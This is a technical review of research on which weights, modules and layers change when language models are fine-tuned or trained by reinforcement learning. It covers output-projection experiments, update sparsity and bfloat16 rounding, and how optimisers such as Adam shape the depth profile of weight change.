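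The match on AIME is less exact than it looks, because a score of 11 out of 30 problems is noisy. On GPQA, training the output projection gained only seven questions over the original model, while training everything gained 21. Qwen2.5-14B gave a similar result, with gains of seven and 16 questions. GPQA has 198 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, or seven questions, and the gain of seven is within the noise.

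The fully trained model's training loss fell further, which Shao and Wu take as evidence that it overfitted, using its large MLP to memorise the examples. But it scored at least as well as every other run on all three tests, so any memorising doesn't seem to have hurt it.

A more serious problem is that Shao and Wu never trained an equally large set of other weights for comparison. Adding the output projection more than doubled the number of trainable weights, and almost any 1.7 billion extra weights might have helped. The query projection would have been a good control because it has the same shape in this model. The MLPs of four layers could also have served, since together they have about 1.7 billion weights. Their NeurIPS 2025 version has the same table and no such control.

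Even with that control, the experiment would show only that the output projection can learn the task when most other weights are frozen, because the ability has to go in whichever weights are free to change. When every weight is free, the ability may be spread across many modules or stored mainly in another one. BERT is a reason for similar caution, since it could learn a paraphrase task with its last two layers frozen. Shao and Wu also don't report which module changed most when they trained all the weights on s1K, so the large change and the successful training come from different models and datasets.

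### Comparisons of equal size

LoRA makes it easier to match the number of trainable weights, because researchers can choose the rank of the update. *LoRA Without Regret*, a report by the American AI company Thinking Machines, compares attention with the MLP in Llama-3.1-8B this way. Attention at rank 256 had 0.25 billion trainable weights, and the MLP at rank 128 had 0.24 billion. Training only attention gave clearly worse results than training only the MLP, and training both was no better than training the MLP alone.

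This is evidence against a special role for the output projection, which was one of the attention matrices trained. If it were the best place to learn reasoning, training attention should have worked at least as well as an MLP update of the same size. Thinking Machines also found that training attention worked less well than training the MLP on a small set of reasoning examples and in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. However, the comparison on reasoning examples used the same rank for both, which gave the MLP about twice as many trainable weights. Thinking Machines never trained the output projection alone, so their results don't rule out that it does better than the rest of attention.

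Other work also favours the MLP. In *Reasoning-Preserving Fine-Tuning of Post-RL LLMs with Null-Basis LoRA* (2026), researchers taught new tasks to reasoning models based on Qwen2.5. Training only the MLP gave an average accuracy within a point of that from training the full set of modules. Training only the query, key and value projections did much worse. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the 3B model scored 44.9% instead of 93.7%. However, the MLP update was probably larger, and this comparison didn't isolate the output projection either.

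*LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) compares training only the gate, up or down projection of the MLP to make reasoning models safer without weakening their reasoning. The matrices have the same two dimensions, in reverse order for the down projection, so LoRA updates of equal rank have the same number of trainable weights. The up projection gave the best balance of safety and reasoning, and the down projection did noticeably worse. On coding tests, training the up projection alone beat training the whole MLP.

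Which matrix a developer trains can therefore matter even when the number of weights is the same. But if training only the up projection can be enough on some tasks, and training only the output projection can be enough on others, then success with one matrix doesn't show that an ability is located only there.

*GRIP* (2026) avoids the problem of frozen weights by mixing two finished models, the Instruct and Thinking versions of Qwen3-4B. It moved either attention or the MLP from its Instruct weights to its Thinking weights in ten steps, while holding the other halfway between the two models. When attention changed, the average score on five benchmarks stayed between 0.690 and 0.722, and answers became 26% longer. Changing the MLP raised the score from 0.612 to 0.782 and made answers 178% longer.

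In this pair, the MLP accounts for most of the difference in accuracy and length. That fits poorly with the claim that reasoning in general depends mainly on the output projection. The MLP has nearly three times as many weights as attention in Qwen3-4B, so its larger effect isn't surprising, but attention's effect was small even allowing for that. *GRIP* also gives a reason to doubt the evidence from the failed MLP swap at 1.5B, since an MLP from a reasoning model can evidently improve another model when the attention weights are closer to those that MLP was trained with.

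### What the enlarged output projection might do

If reasoning isn't mainly stored in the output projection, we still need to explain why that matrix grew. Multiplying it by 1.4 leaves a layer's attention pattern unchanged but makes everything attention adds to the residual stream 1.4 times as large. He and Cao suggest that this concentrates the model's confidence on a few tokens. When the model is unsure whether to stop, it is then less likely to choose the token that ends the answer, so it reasons for longer. This would fit the results of the swaps, which lengthened answers at both 1.5B and 7B but improved accuracy only at 1.5B.

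Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *GRRR*, provide evidence that points the other way. They write a base matrix as W = UΣVᵀ, where V holds input directions, U holds output directions and Σ lists the strength of each connection between them. They then express the weight difference in the same terms:

P = UᵀΔW V

The diagonal entries of P are changes to the strength of existing connections, so enlarging the whole matrix uniformly affects only the diagonal. The off-diagonal entries connect input directions to different output directions. When a matrix isn't square, part of ΔW can also lie outside these directions.

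Qi and colleagues removed the diagonal part from all seven modules in every layer and tested the models on five mathematics benchmarks. For 24 of the 25 training stages that had improved the average score by at least a point, the score stayed within 4.3 points of the fully trained model's. The exception was the 1.5B R1 distillation, the model behind the successful swap, which lost 20.3 points. Its average use of "Wait" rose from 46 to 172 per answer, and it often kept changing direction without reaching an answer. If the enlargement mainly prolongs reasoning, removing it should have made the answers shorter. But the experiment changed all the modules at once, so the output projection may not have caused this.

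In a related test, He and Cao replaced the same distilled model's singular values with a scaled copy of the base model's. The altered model's score on school mathematics problems rose from 62.9% to 69.5%. However, they limited answers to 1,024 tokens, less than a tenth of the distilled model's average answer length on AIME, so the higher score may only mean that the altered model finished sooner.

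A much simpler experiment would help separate these possibilities. A researcher could multiply every output projection in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by 1.36, change nothing else, and compare the result with Shao and Wu's mixture on several hundred problems. If the two models did equally well, the mixture's improvement would have come from stronger attention output, and the new directions in the output projection would have contributed little.

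## Does reinforcement learning change fewer weights, and in different layers?

The DeepSeek models that Shao and Wu studied had learned to reason through SFT on written answers. Reinforcement learning seems to change a model much less. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models with the checkpoints they started from and found that most weights had not changed. They concluded that reinforcement learning trains a small "subnetwork" spread evenly over all the layers. Later work supports the even spread, but rounding and low learning rates explain much of why so many weights stayed the same.

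### How many weights stay the same?

Mukherjee and colleagues measured update sparsity, the share of individual weights that stayed the same. In ten models trained by seven reinforcement learning methods, it ranged from 68.5% for DeepSeekMath 7B to 96.0% for a version of Eurus 7B. In three models after SFT, it was 6% to 15%.

Their definition of reinforcement learning is broad enough to include preference training on fixed sets of rated answers, which six of the ten models had. Only the other four wrote answers during training and learned from the scores. The share of unchanged weights was high in both groups. It was 86.0% even for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained directly from a base model with over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

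### What rounding hides

All these comparisons use weights in bfloat16, which keeps only 8 significant bits, so the gap between neighbouring storable values grows with the size of the weight. Near 0.02 the gap is about 0.00012. If training moves such a weight by less than half that, the saved file will normally still contain the old value.

| Weight near | Gap between storable values | Change needed to show up | Steps needed at a learning rate of 0.000001 |
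|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.000015 | 0.000008 | 8 |
| 0.02 | 0.00012 | 0.00006 | 61 |
| 0.2 | 0.00098 | 0.0005 | 488 |
| 1.2 | 0.0078 | 0.004 | 3,906 |

The last column assumes that every step moves the weight by the full learning rate in the same direction. In practice the steps partly cancel, so a visible change takes longer.

Training software usually keeps a more precise float32 copy of the weights, where small updates can add up, and rounds it to bfloat16 each time the model runs. At a learning rate of 0.000003, Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of the rounded values stayed the same from one training step to the next, although nearly every weight received a gradient. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports a similar figure for a 30-billion-weight Qwen3 model and attributes the small number of changes to the rounding, not to the float32 update.

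Training may therefore have changed a weight even if the weight difference is zero. But the released model runs on the rounded values, so its new behaviour must come from the weights that changed in the file.

The count of changed weights also depends on the tolerance used. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. For weights smaller than about 0.002, neighbouring bfloat16 values are closer together than that, so the test counts some changed weights as unchanged. They repeated the count with a much stricter tolerance in their appendix.

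| Model | Training method | Unchanged, tolerance 0.00001 | Unchanged, tolerance 0.00000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus 7B | KTO (preference training) | 96.0% | 71.8% |
| Tulu 3 70B | DPO (preference training) | 95.2% | 87.6% |
| Tulu 3 8B | DPO (preference training) | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | PPO (reinforcement learning) | 80.8% | 52.5% |
| Eurus-2 7B | PRIME (reinforcement learning) | 77.0% | 75.3% |
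| DeepSeekMath 7B | GRPO (reinforcement learning) | 68.5% | 68.1% |

According to the abstract, reinforcement learning updates 5% to 30% of the weights. With the stricter tolerance, the range for the 12 models in the appendix is 12% to 50%.

*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counts a weight as unchanged only if its stored value is exactly the same. Under this test too, reinforcement learning left more weights unchanged than SFT did, at 36% to 92% compared with 0.6% to 18.8%. For one mathematics model, DeepScaleR-1.5B, the paper reports 53.8% unchanged, while *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 77.4% for the same model using the looser tolerance. *Sparsity Curse* also reports an SFT model with 60.4% unchanged and a reinforcement learning model with only 46.5%, so the results for the two kinds of training overlap.

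### Nearly every matrix still changes

Post-training seems to change almost the whole model if we count changed tensors instead of changed weights. This is consistent with a high share of weights staying the same, because a tensor counts as changed if even one of its entries differs. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 16.8 million entries. If 96% stay the same, about 670,000 still change. Even if only one entry in a million changed, we would expect about 17 changes in the matrix.

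The main exceptions are the normalisation weights, which Mukherjee and colleagues found almost never change. Rounding could explain this, because these weights are often much larger than those in the matrices. At a learning rate of 0.000001, a normalisation weight of 1.2 would need at least 3,906 steps in the same direction to change. Wu and colleagues found the same after SFT, so it isn't specific to reinforcement learning.

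Mukherjee and colleagues also found that the rank of the matrices' weight differences averaged more than 99% of the maximum in all four models they tested. They concluded that the updates span almost the full space available to each matrix. But this is weak evidence of what the model learned, because hundreds of thousands of scattered changes almost always produce full rank. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) also finds that the updates use many directions, but that the improvement in reasoning came mainly from the strongest one.

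### Training only the weights that changed

To test whether training the subnetwork alone was enough, Mukherjee and colleagues trained a model normally and recorded which weights had changed. They then repeated the training from the same starting checkpoint with all the other weights frozen. They did this once with DPO and once with PRIME. The restricted models did slightly better than the fully trained ones. With DPO, the average score on five tests was 41.9%, compared with 40.3% for full training, and with PRIME, the score on MATH-500 was 72.2%, compared with 69.8%.

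They also report that the restricted and full versions ended up nearly identical, with 94.0% of weights the same for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME. These figures include the frozen weights, which match automatically because they are the ones that barely moved in the full run. If the full runs left about as many weights unchanged as training the published models did, only about two thirds of the trainable weights ended up the same for DPO, and a little over half for PRIME.

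The experiment shows that the other weights weren't needed, but the chosen ones may not be special. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) reports that training randomly chosen subnetworks can match full reinforcement learning, although sparser ones need a higher learning rate. The subnetwork that changed may be only one of many small sets of weights that could be trained to do the same task.

### Why do some weights change and not others?

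Zhu and colleagues explain the pattern with what they call the Three-Gate Theory. It applies to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and has three parts:

1. Each step changes the model's output probabilities only slightly. The model learns from its own answers, and most algorithms limit how far the probabilities can move in one step.
2. The structure of the pretrained weights steers the step. A matrix has some directions in which a small change greatly affects the output and others in which it has little effect. With a limit on the change in output, the weights can move further in the less sensitive directions.
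3. Rounding to bfloat16 hides the smallest changes, so the update looks sparser than it is.

The first part comes with a bound. If a step changes the output distribution by at most K, measured by KL divergence (which is 0 for identical distributions), then for small steps

‖ΔW‖_F ≤ √(2K/μ)

where μ is the sensitivity of the output in the least sensitive direction the update uses. This limits the size of a single step. It does not limit the total after thousands of steps, and it does not give the step's direction.

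Zhu and colleagues rely on experiments for the direction of the changes. They compared five models trained from the same 1.5-billion-weight checkpoint with different data and algorithms. For pairs of these models, the layer 13 weights that changed in both made up 55% to 60% of those that changed in either, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance. The changed weights also formed stripes along certain rows and columns.

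This is good evidence that the starting model influences which weights visibly change. But rounding would produce some overlap by itself, because small weights visibly change more easily in every run. Wu and colleagues compared the updates from pairs of reinforcement learning runs with the same starting model and found cosine similarities close to zero in nearly every layer, so the overlap doesn't mean that the models learned the same thing.

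Zhu and colleagues also looked at "principal weights", the largest entries in a simplified version of each matrix that keeps only its strongest directions. Reinforcement learning changed these weights less often than expected by chance, which they take as evidence that it avoids the sensitive directions. However, principal weights also tend to be large, and rounding to bfloat16 hides bigger changes in larger weights. When they excluded principal weights that were small in the original matrix, the overlap between principal and changed weights fell further, as rounding would also cause. Repeating the count on the float32 weights would distinguish the two explanations.

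They also rotated the value and output projections in two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base and shuffled the attention heads in one of them, without changing what the model computes. After training, the overlap between the weights changed in this run and those changed in an ordinary run fell to chance in those two layers and stayed high elsewhere. They conclude that the pretrained structure causes the pattern. But after a shuffle, a comparison by position would show less overlap even if training had changed the same weights. Undoing the shuffle before comparing would have been a fairer test.

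Training experiments avoid this problem. Zhu and colleagues trained only the principal half of the weights in the 1.5B model and got an average of 53.8% on four mathematics tests. Training only the other half gave 55.4%, and training everything gave 57.4%. The order was the same after longer training. The gap between the halves is small, but it supports the idea that principal weights are a poor place to make changes in reinforcement learning.

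### Precision, learning rate or the model's own answers?

Zhu and colleagues also raised the learning rate, and most of the sparsity disappeared. They cite work by Shenfeld and colleagues in which storing weights in float32 had much the same effect but didn't improve performance. Both results are hard to reconcile with the idea that most weights get no training signal.

They still argue that precision can't be the whole explanation, because small changes add up in the float32 copy. A weight near 0.02 would soon change visibly if training kept pushing it in one direction, but pushes in different directions can cancel and leave it looking unchanged. If each of 3,000 steps moved it up or down by 0.000001 at random, it would typically end up about 0.000055 from where it started, just below the 0.00006 needed to show up.

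Miahi and Belilovsky consider the learning rate more important. In their experiments, reinforcement learning became unstable above a learning rate of about 0.000005. Developers therefore have to use low rates, at which most individual steps are too small to show after rounding.

Mukherjee and colleagues instead attributed the sparsity mainly to training on answers that the model was already likely to give. SFT on a Qwen model's own correct answers left 91.2% of its weights unchanged, while SFT of a Llama model on outside answers left only 6.8% unchanged. However, these are different models, and their training settings may also have differed.

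Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, tested this explanation by training a small Llama model to match the output probabilities of a larger one, using text written by either model. At a learning rate of 0.00001, 85% to 90% of the weights changed by less than a millionth. At 0.00005, only 52% to 60% did. With other settings equal, training on the small model's own text never produced a sparser update than training on the large model's.

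They also looked up the learning rates used to train the models that Mukherjee and colleagues had compared. The median was 0.000005 for SFT and 0.0000005 for reinforcement learning and preference training, so this tenfold difference could explain much of the original contrast. But in one model, trained with a preference method called ORPO, 76.9% of the weights stayed the same even though the learning rate was 0.000008, higher than the 0.000005 used for the 8B Tulu SFT model. Other factors, such as the number of training steps, probably matter too.

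The experiment by Piskorz and colleagues is the best evidence against a special role for the model's own answers, but it used distillation and models of at most 1.5 billion weights. It doesn't rule out other differences between reinforcement learning and SFT. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) compares the two with the same learning rate and amount of data. Removing part of the update clearly lowered performance after reinforcement learning but did little harm after SFT. Reinforcement learning may therefore make fewer redundant changes, even if rounding exaggerates how few weights it changes.

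Two of the original researchers have since proposed another explanation. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, measure how much each weight affects the probabilities of the model's own answers. This quantity, the diagonal Fisher information F_i, is the average squared derivative of an answer's log-probability with respect to weight i. They prove that the expected gradient g_i satisfies

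|g_i| ≤ a√F_i

In reinforcement learning, a is the typical spread of rewards among answers to the same prompt. A weight that hardly affects the model's own answers must therefore have a small expected gradient.

They tested this on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The 1% of weights with the highest F_i included 47% of the 1% with the largest gradients. Training only the top 0.1% gave 85% of the improvement from full training, much more than training a random set of the same size did. A useful subnetwork can therefore be found before training begins. The bound is less successful at explaining which weights stay the same, because with Adam a weight with a small gradient can still move a long way.

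### Is there a "reasoning layer"?

None of these explanations depends much on depth. Mukherjee and colleagues examined two models layer by layer and found the changed weights spread fairly evenly over the layers and the modules inside them. Wu and colleagues found the same even pattern across the layers of 7B reinforcement learning models. The clearest difference they report is that SFT changed the output head, which is outside the layers, much more than reinforcement learning did. So there is little sign that reinforcement learning and SFT change different layers.

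The share of changed weights is an imperfect way to compare layers, because a layer with larger weights will show fewer changes after rounding even if training moved it just as far. But the size of the change also looks fairly even across layers. In the 40-layer chess model from *The Weight of Silence*, every layer contributed a similar share of the change from reinforcement learning, with a slight rise in the last third.

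Gradients follow a similar pattern. In *When Gradient Importance Lies* (2026), the 30% of layers with the largest gradients during reinforcement learning accounted for only 35.7% of the total, compared with 30% if the spread were even. In the same paper, giving the layers with small gradients less capacity, by cutting the rank of their LoRA updates from 32 to 20, lowered accuracy, so those layers were useful.

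With a spread this even, a ranking by size of change can't identify a reasoning layer, because the top layer's lead may be tiny.

Layers whose weights change by similar amounts can still differ in how much they affect behaviour. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) compares two 64-layer models trained by reinforcement learning on code, which balance the correctness and efficiency of their programs differently. The squared difference between their weights was almost uniform from layer 2 to layer 63. In mixtures built from the layers of both models, the first and last 16 layers had almost no effect on that balance. Layers 24 to 31 contained about an eighth of the squared weight difference but accounted for roughly half of the difference in behaviour.

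## Why might a layer change more for reasons unrelated to its role?

An optimiser can move one layer's weights further than another's even if both layers learn equally useful things. To interpret a depth profile, we need to know what profile the training method would produce by itself. This profile depends mainly on the optimiser's formula and on a few settings that developers sometimes choose separately for different parts of a model.

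### Plain gradient descent follows gradient size

At each step, plain gradient descent multiplies a weight's gradient g by the learning rate η and subtracts the result. After T steps the weight has moved by

Δw = −η(g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T)

If the gradients in layer 30 are ten times as large as those in layer 3, and the gradients in both layers are equally consistent in direction from step to step, the weights in layer 30 move ten times as far.

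The size of a layer's gradients is a poor guide to its role because it depends partly on how the weights happen to be scaled. For example, doubling a neuron's row in the up projection and halving its column in the down projection doesn't change the MLP's output, but it halves the row's gradients and doubles the column's. The next step of plain gradient descent would then move the row half as far and the column twice as far.

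### Adam mostly ignores gradient size

Most developers of language models instead use Adam or its variant AdamW. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, described an optimiser that keeps two running averages for each weight: m, the average of its recent gradients, and v, the average of their squares. Each step is

Δw = −η · m / (√v + ε)

The term ε, usually 0.00000001, prevents division by zero. If all of a weight's gradients were 100 times as large, m and √v would both be 100 times as large and the step would stay the same. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of models that fine-tuning has made harmful, works through the first step, when the averages contain only one gradient. The ratio is then g/|g|, so every weight with a non-zero gradient moves up or down by almost exactly η.

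Later steps are usually smaller because successive gradients partly cancel. With the usual setting for m, a formula in *Ada2MS* (2026) puts the typical step between 0.23η, when the gradients are pure noise, and η, when they are all the same. *AdaMuon* (2025) cites a measured value of about 0.2η, close to the pure-noise figure. Occasional steps can be larger. Kingma and Ba give a limit of about 3.2η for a weight whose gradient was zero at every earlier step, and Miahi and Belilovsky use a safer limit of 10η.

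To estimate the total movement, suppose each gradient pushes a weight up or down by η. If all the pushes have the same sign, the weight moves by ηT. If their signs are random, most of them cancel and the weight typically ends up η√T from where it started. The averaging in m hardly affects these totals, because it spreads each push over several steps without making it smaller overall. With η = 0.00001 and T = 1,000, the two distances are 0.01 and about 0.0003.

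Between these extremes, if a fraction p of the pushes go in one direction, the typical distance is η√(a²T² + (1 − a²)T), where a = 2p − 1.

| Pushes in the same direction | Typical distance moved | As a share of a weight of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0003 | 1.6% |
| 52% | 0.0005 | 2.5% |
| 55% | 0.0010 | 5.2% |
| 60% | 0.0020 | 10% |
| 100% | 0.0100 | 50% |

Over 1,000 steps, a layer whose weights receive 55% of their updates in one direction moves about three times as far as a layer with random updates, whatever the size of either layer's gradients. *Dissecting Adam* (2017) similarly describes Adam as following the sign of the gradient and taking smaller steps where the gradient is noisier. BERT's distance from its base model grew roughly with the square root of the number of steps, as it would if the updates were mostly random.

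The same data can move a layer further per step when batches are larger, because averaging over more examples makes the sign of each gradient more reliable. Agreement between gradients therefore depends partly on batch size, though it may also tell us something about what the layer is learning, since it means that many examples would change the layer in the same way.

If gradients are equally consistent from step to step in every layer, Adam moves every weight by about the same amount, so the RMS change is about the same in every layer. In a model whose later layers have larger weights, Adam alone would therefore make the relative change smaller in later layers, even if every layer learned the same amount.

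### Do gradients fade before they reach the early layers?

Shrinking gradients do not generally explain why late layers change most in current language models, although this is a common explanation. Training computes gradients backwards from the output, so they can shrink before they reach the early layers. This would make weight change increase towards the later layers only if the gradients did shrink and the optimiser preserved the difference, and neither is generally true of these models.

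Whether gradients fade depends on where the model applies normalisation (LN). The original transformer and BERT normalise after adding each update to the residual stream, an arrangement called Post-LN. Most recent models normalise only the input to each update, which is called Pre-LN. If F is the attention or MLP computation, then

Post-LN: x′ = LN(x + F(x))

Pre-LN: x′ = x + F(LN(x))

The fading account has some basis for Post-LN models. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) estimates that, at the start of training, the gradient in layer l of an L-layer Post-LN model contains a factor of (2/3)^((L−l)/2). This factor is about 0.11 in the first of 12 layers. In a Pre-LN model, part of the gradient travels back along the residual stream without passing through any F.

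*NormFormer* (Shleifer, Weston and Ott, 2021) measured the gradients of one MLP matrix per layer in 12-layer models at the beginning of pretraining. The later layers had much larger gradients in the Post-LN model, while the early layers had the largest gradients in the Pre-LN model. Most current models use Pre-LN, so the common explanation that later layers receive larger gradients is wrong for them, at least early in pretraining.

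These results may not apply to fine-tuning a pretrained model. *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (2026) points out that the direct path through a Pre-LN model doesn't by itself set a lower limit on the total gradient. The lack of such a path in Post-LN doesn't prove that gradients must fade, either. In *Understanding the Difficulty of Training Transformers*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2020) found that gradients in Post-LN translation models faded in the decoder, which writes the translation, but not in the encoder, which reads the original sentence. BERT is an encoder, so even its gradients may not have faded much.

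Adam would remove most of the effect of uneven gradients on the size of weight changes. Liu and colleagues compared gradients with weight changes in the attention matrices of an 18-layer Pre-LN encoder. The gradients were very uneven, but the weight changes from one pass through the data to the next were similar in size. A small gradient produces a clearly smaller step only when it is close to ε, the small constant Adam adds to the denominator when it calculates the step. With the usual ε of 0.00000001, a weight whose gradient always equals ε takes steps half the normal size.

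Wang tested the link between gradients and weight changes in Gemma-2-2B. Using 12 short English texts, Wang calculated each layer's gradient in the base model and divided it by the size of the layer's weights. Across the 26 layers, the correlation between this value and the cosine distance between the layer's base and instruct weights was −0.12. The first 12 layers had slightly larger gradients on average (0.0447 compared with 0.0402) but changed less.

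Wang takes this lack of correlation as evidence against the idea that layers change most where gradients are largest. But that result is unsurprising if Google trained the instruct model with Adam or something similar. The test is also limited because it used general text instead of the real training data, measured gradients only at the starting checkpoint, and used only the cosine measure of change, which conflicts with relative change for this model.

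### Weight decay shrinks every layer

Many developers use weight decay, which pulls weights slightly towards zero at every step. AdamW does this separately from the gradient step by subtracting ηλw, where λ is the strength of the decay. If the gradient does nothing, a weight that starts at w₀ ends at

w_T = w₀(1 − ηλ)^T ≈ w₀e^(−ηλT)

With a learning rate η of 0.00001, T = 1,000 steps and a weight decay coefficient λ of 0.1, weight decay alone shrinks every decayed weight by about 0.1% (ηλT = 0.001) and leaves each decayed matrix with a cosine of exactly 1 to the original. The relative change is the same for all of these matrices, but the Frobenius norm of the change is largest in the layers with the largest weights.

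Decay shrinks a weight of 0.02 by 0.00002, about one sixteenth of the distance that random pushes move it. If nothing else moved the weight, rounding to bfloat16 would normally hide a change this small.

Weight decay matters more in long training runs. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and 50,000 steps, ηλT is 0.5, and a weight with no gradient shrinks by 39%. A layer that gets no gradient from the new data could therefore have a relative change of 0.39 without having learned anything. But decay can't explain the low cosines of Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen2.5-Math, because uniform shrinking doesn't change the cosine.

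Weight decay shrinks all weights by the same proportion only if the optimiser applies it separately from the gradient. If developers instead add the decay term to the gradient in plain Adam, the optimiser divides it by √v, where v is a running average of the squared gradient, so decay is stronger for weights with small gradients. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends AdamW partly because its decay is uniform. Many developers also exempt normalisation weights from decay, so it shrinks the surrounding matrices but not those weights.

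### Settings that treat parts of the model differently

Some developers give early layers a lower learning rate, hoping to preserve general knowledge stored there. A typical scheme multiplies the rate by 0.95 for each layer down from the output. The first layer of a 12-layer model then trains at 57% of the last layer's rate, and the first layer of a 32-layer model at 20%. Under Adam, the distance a weight moves is proportional to its learning rate, whether its gradients agree from step to step or cancel out. In the 32-layer model, this scheme alone would make the last layer move five times as far as the first.

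If a developer freezes a layer throughout training, its weight difference is exactly zero. Some developers unfreeze layers gradually, starting near the output, which gives the late layers more training steps. The final checkpoint's documentation may not mention either choice.

Gradient clipping usually has little effect on which layers change most. When the gradient of the whole model is too large, the standard method multiplies it by one factor, which keeps the relative sizes of the layers' gradients the same in that step. If the factor were the same at every step, Adam would cancel it. In practice the factor is smaller for batches with unusually large gradients, so a layer that learned mainly from those batches would move less. Under plain gradient descent, clipping each layer separately could have a much larger effect on how much each layer changes relative to the others.

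LoRA introduces an effect of the starting values. Developers normally set B to zero and fill A with random numbers, so that the update sBA starts at zero. Write G for the gradient of the full matrix W. The gradients of the two thin matrices are then

gradient of B = sGAᵀ

gradient of A = sBᵀG = 0

In LoRA's first training step, only B changes. Under Adam, each entry of B moves by about the learning rate η, so a typical entry of the weight update sBA is sη√r times the typical size of the entries in A, where s is the scaling factor and r is the rank. Many implementations initialize A with smaller random entries when the matrix has more inputs. In Llama-3.1-8B, the down projection has 14,336 inputs and the query projection has 4,096, so with the same rank and learning rate, a typical entry of the down projection's first update would be about half as large as the query projection's. This affects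 comparisons between modules more than between layers.

A newer optimiser called Muon adjusts each step so that it is equally strong in all of the matrix's directions. *Muon Can Outperform Dedicated Continual Learning Methods* (2026) shows that, for a matrix with n rows and k columns, the RMS size of each step is η/√max(n, k). In the Llama example, this also moves entries of the down projection about half as far as those of the query projection. Developers often rescale Muon's steps to match AdamW, which removes the difference. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models pretrained with Muon, so researchers can't assume that every recent checkpoint was trained with Adam.

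### Representational change in 240 training runs

The formulas predict what equal layers would do, but they don't show how much of a real depth profile comes from the optimiser. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026) studied this in 240 fine-tuning runs on 15 models with 125 million to 6.9 billion weights. The models included BERT, several text-generating transformers, and two non-transformers, Mamba and RWKV.

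Billa trained the models on sentences from Wikipedia. Some runs continued each model's original task of predicting text, and others used a variation that hides whole phrases. Still others used SimCSE or Barlow Twins, which train a model to turn sentences into useful vectors. The standard runs covered five training setups: AdamW with learning rates that fall by 5% per layer towards the input, AdamW with one rate throughout, LoRA, frozen normalisation weights, and a frozen lower half.

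To measure representational change, Billa ran 290 short texts through each model before and after training and recorded the activations at seven depths. At each depth, Billa rotated one set of activations to match the other as closely as possible and measured the remaining distance, which can range from 0 to about 1.41. The slope of a line fitted to the seven distances measures how much the change increases from input to output.

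The slope was positive in 189 of 190 standard runs. The exception, at −0.03, was CodeGen-350M trained on Barlow Twins with frozen normalisation weights. The slope was also positive in larger models. OPT models with 125 million to 6.7 billion weights had slopes of 0.18 to 0.22 when trained further on text prediction.

A layer's activations can change even when its weights don't, so activation changes are a poor guide to where the weights changed. Billa froze the lower half of BERT and trained the rest to predict hidden words. At the first measured depth, the activations still changed by 0.058, compared with 0.066 when all the layers were trainable. Since the frozen layers' weights couldn't change, their input must have changed, presumably because the embedding was still being trained.

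The training task also affected the slope. BERT's average slope was steepest, at 1.09, when it was trained to judge whether one sentence follows another. BERT had already learned this task in pretraining, but on Billa's data its output head predicted "yes" for 88% of pairs when "yes" was correct for only half. Most examples therefore pushed the model in the same direction. Barlow Twins produced gradients about 60 times as large at the final layer, but they cancelled between examples and the average slope was only 0.57. This fits the prediction that agreement matters more than size under Adam. The BERT result also shows that a biased output head can make the late layers' activations change a lot even when the task isn't new to the model.

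### Forcing every layer to take equal steps

Billa suspected that the slopes might arise because later layers receive larger updates. To test this, Billa added a control called equal-step. After each AdamW step, it rescales the update to every layer so that

‖ΔW‖_F / ‖W‖_F = 0.001

The control rescales each layer's update so that every layer has the same relative change at every step, but keeps the update's direction. For example, if a layer's weights have a norm of 100 and AdamW has just moved them by 0.05, the control doubles the update to 0.1. The large-batch optimisers LARS and LAMB also use the ratio of weight norm to update norm, to keep training stable.

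The table compares the slopes from standard AdamW training with those under the equal-step control. A dash means Billa did not run the control for that task.

| Model | Predicting text, standard | Predicting text, equal-step | SimCSE, standard | SimCSE, equal-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.265 | 0.238 | 0.546 | 0.668 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.513 | 0.605 | 0.849 | −0.006 |
| OPT-125m | 0.208 | 0.296 | 0.332 | −0.233 |
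| OPT-1.3B | 0.219 | 0.099 | 0.216 | – |
| CodeGen-350M | 0.272 | 0.160 | 0.397 | −0.146 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.131 | 0.000 | 0.418 | −0.106 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.174 | 0.265 | 0.323 | – |

Among the smaller models, the slope for predicting text grew or stayed about the same in BERT, GPT-2 and OPT, but shrank in CodeGen and disappeared in Pythia. Billa suggested that this difference came from how the layers are built. In the first three models, the MLP reads the result of the same layer's attention. In Pythia and CodeGen, attention and the MLP read the same input, and the layer adds their outputs. But the order reversed in the larger models, with Pythia-1.4B at 0.265 and OPT-1.3B at 0.099, so Billa treats the difference between the small models as dependent on scale. Each equal-step result also comes from a single run, so we don't know how much another random seed would change it.

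Pythia-160m's layers changed by different amounts under the control, even though the fitted line has a slope of zero. The distance rose from 0.373 near the input to 0.956 at 40% of the model's depth, then fell to 0.479 at the output, and the rise and fall cancel in the fit. Because training continued on the original task, the model still had to predict the next word from its final activations, which may have limited how far they could move.

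The negative slopes for SimCSE probably reflect the control more than the models. Billa explains that this task gives the early layers of text-generating models almost no gradient. The control still forces those layers to move by 0.1% per step, which mostly amplifies noise.

### What the control leaves uncertain

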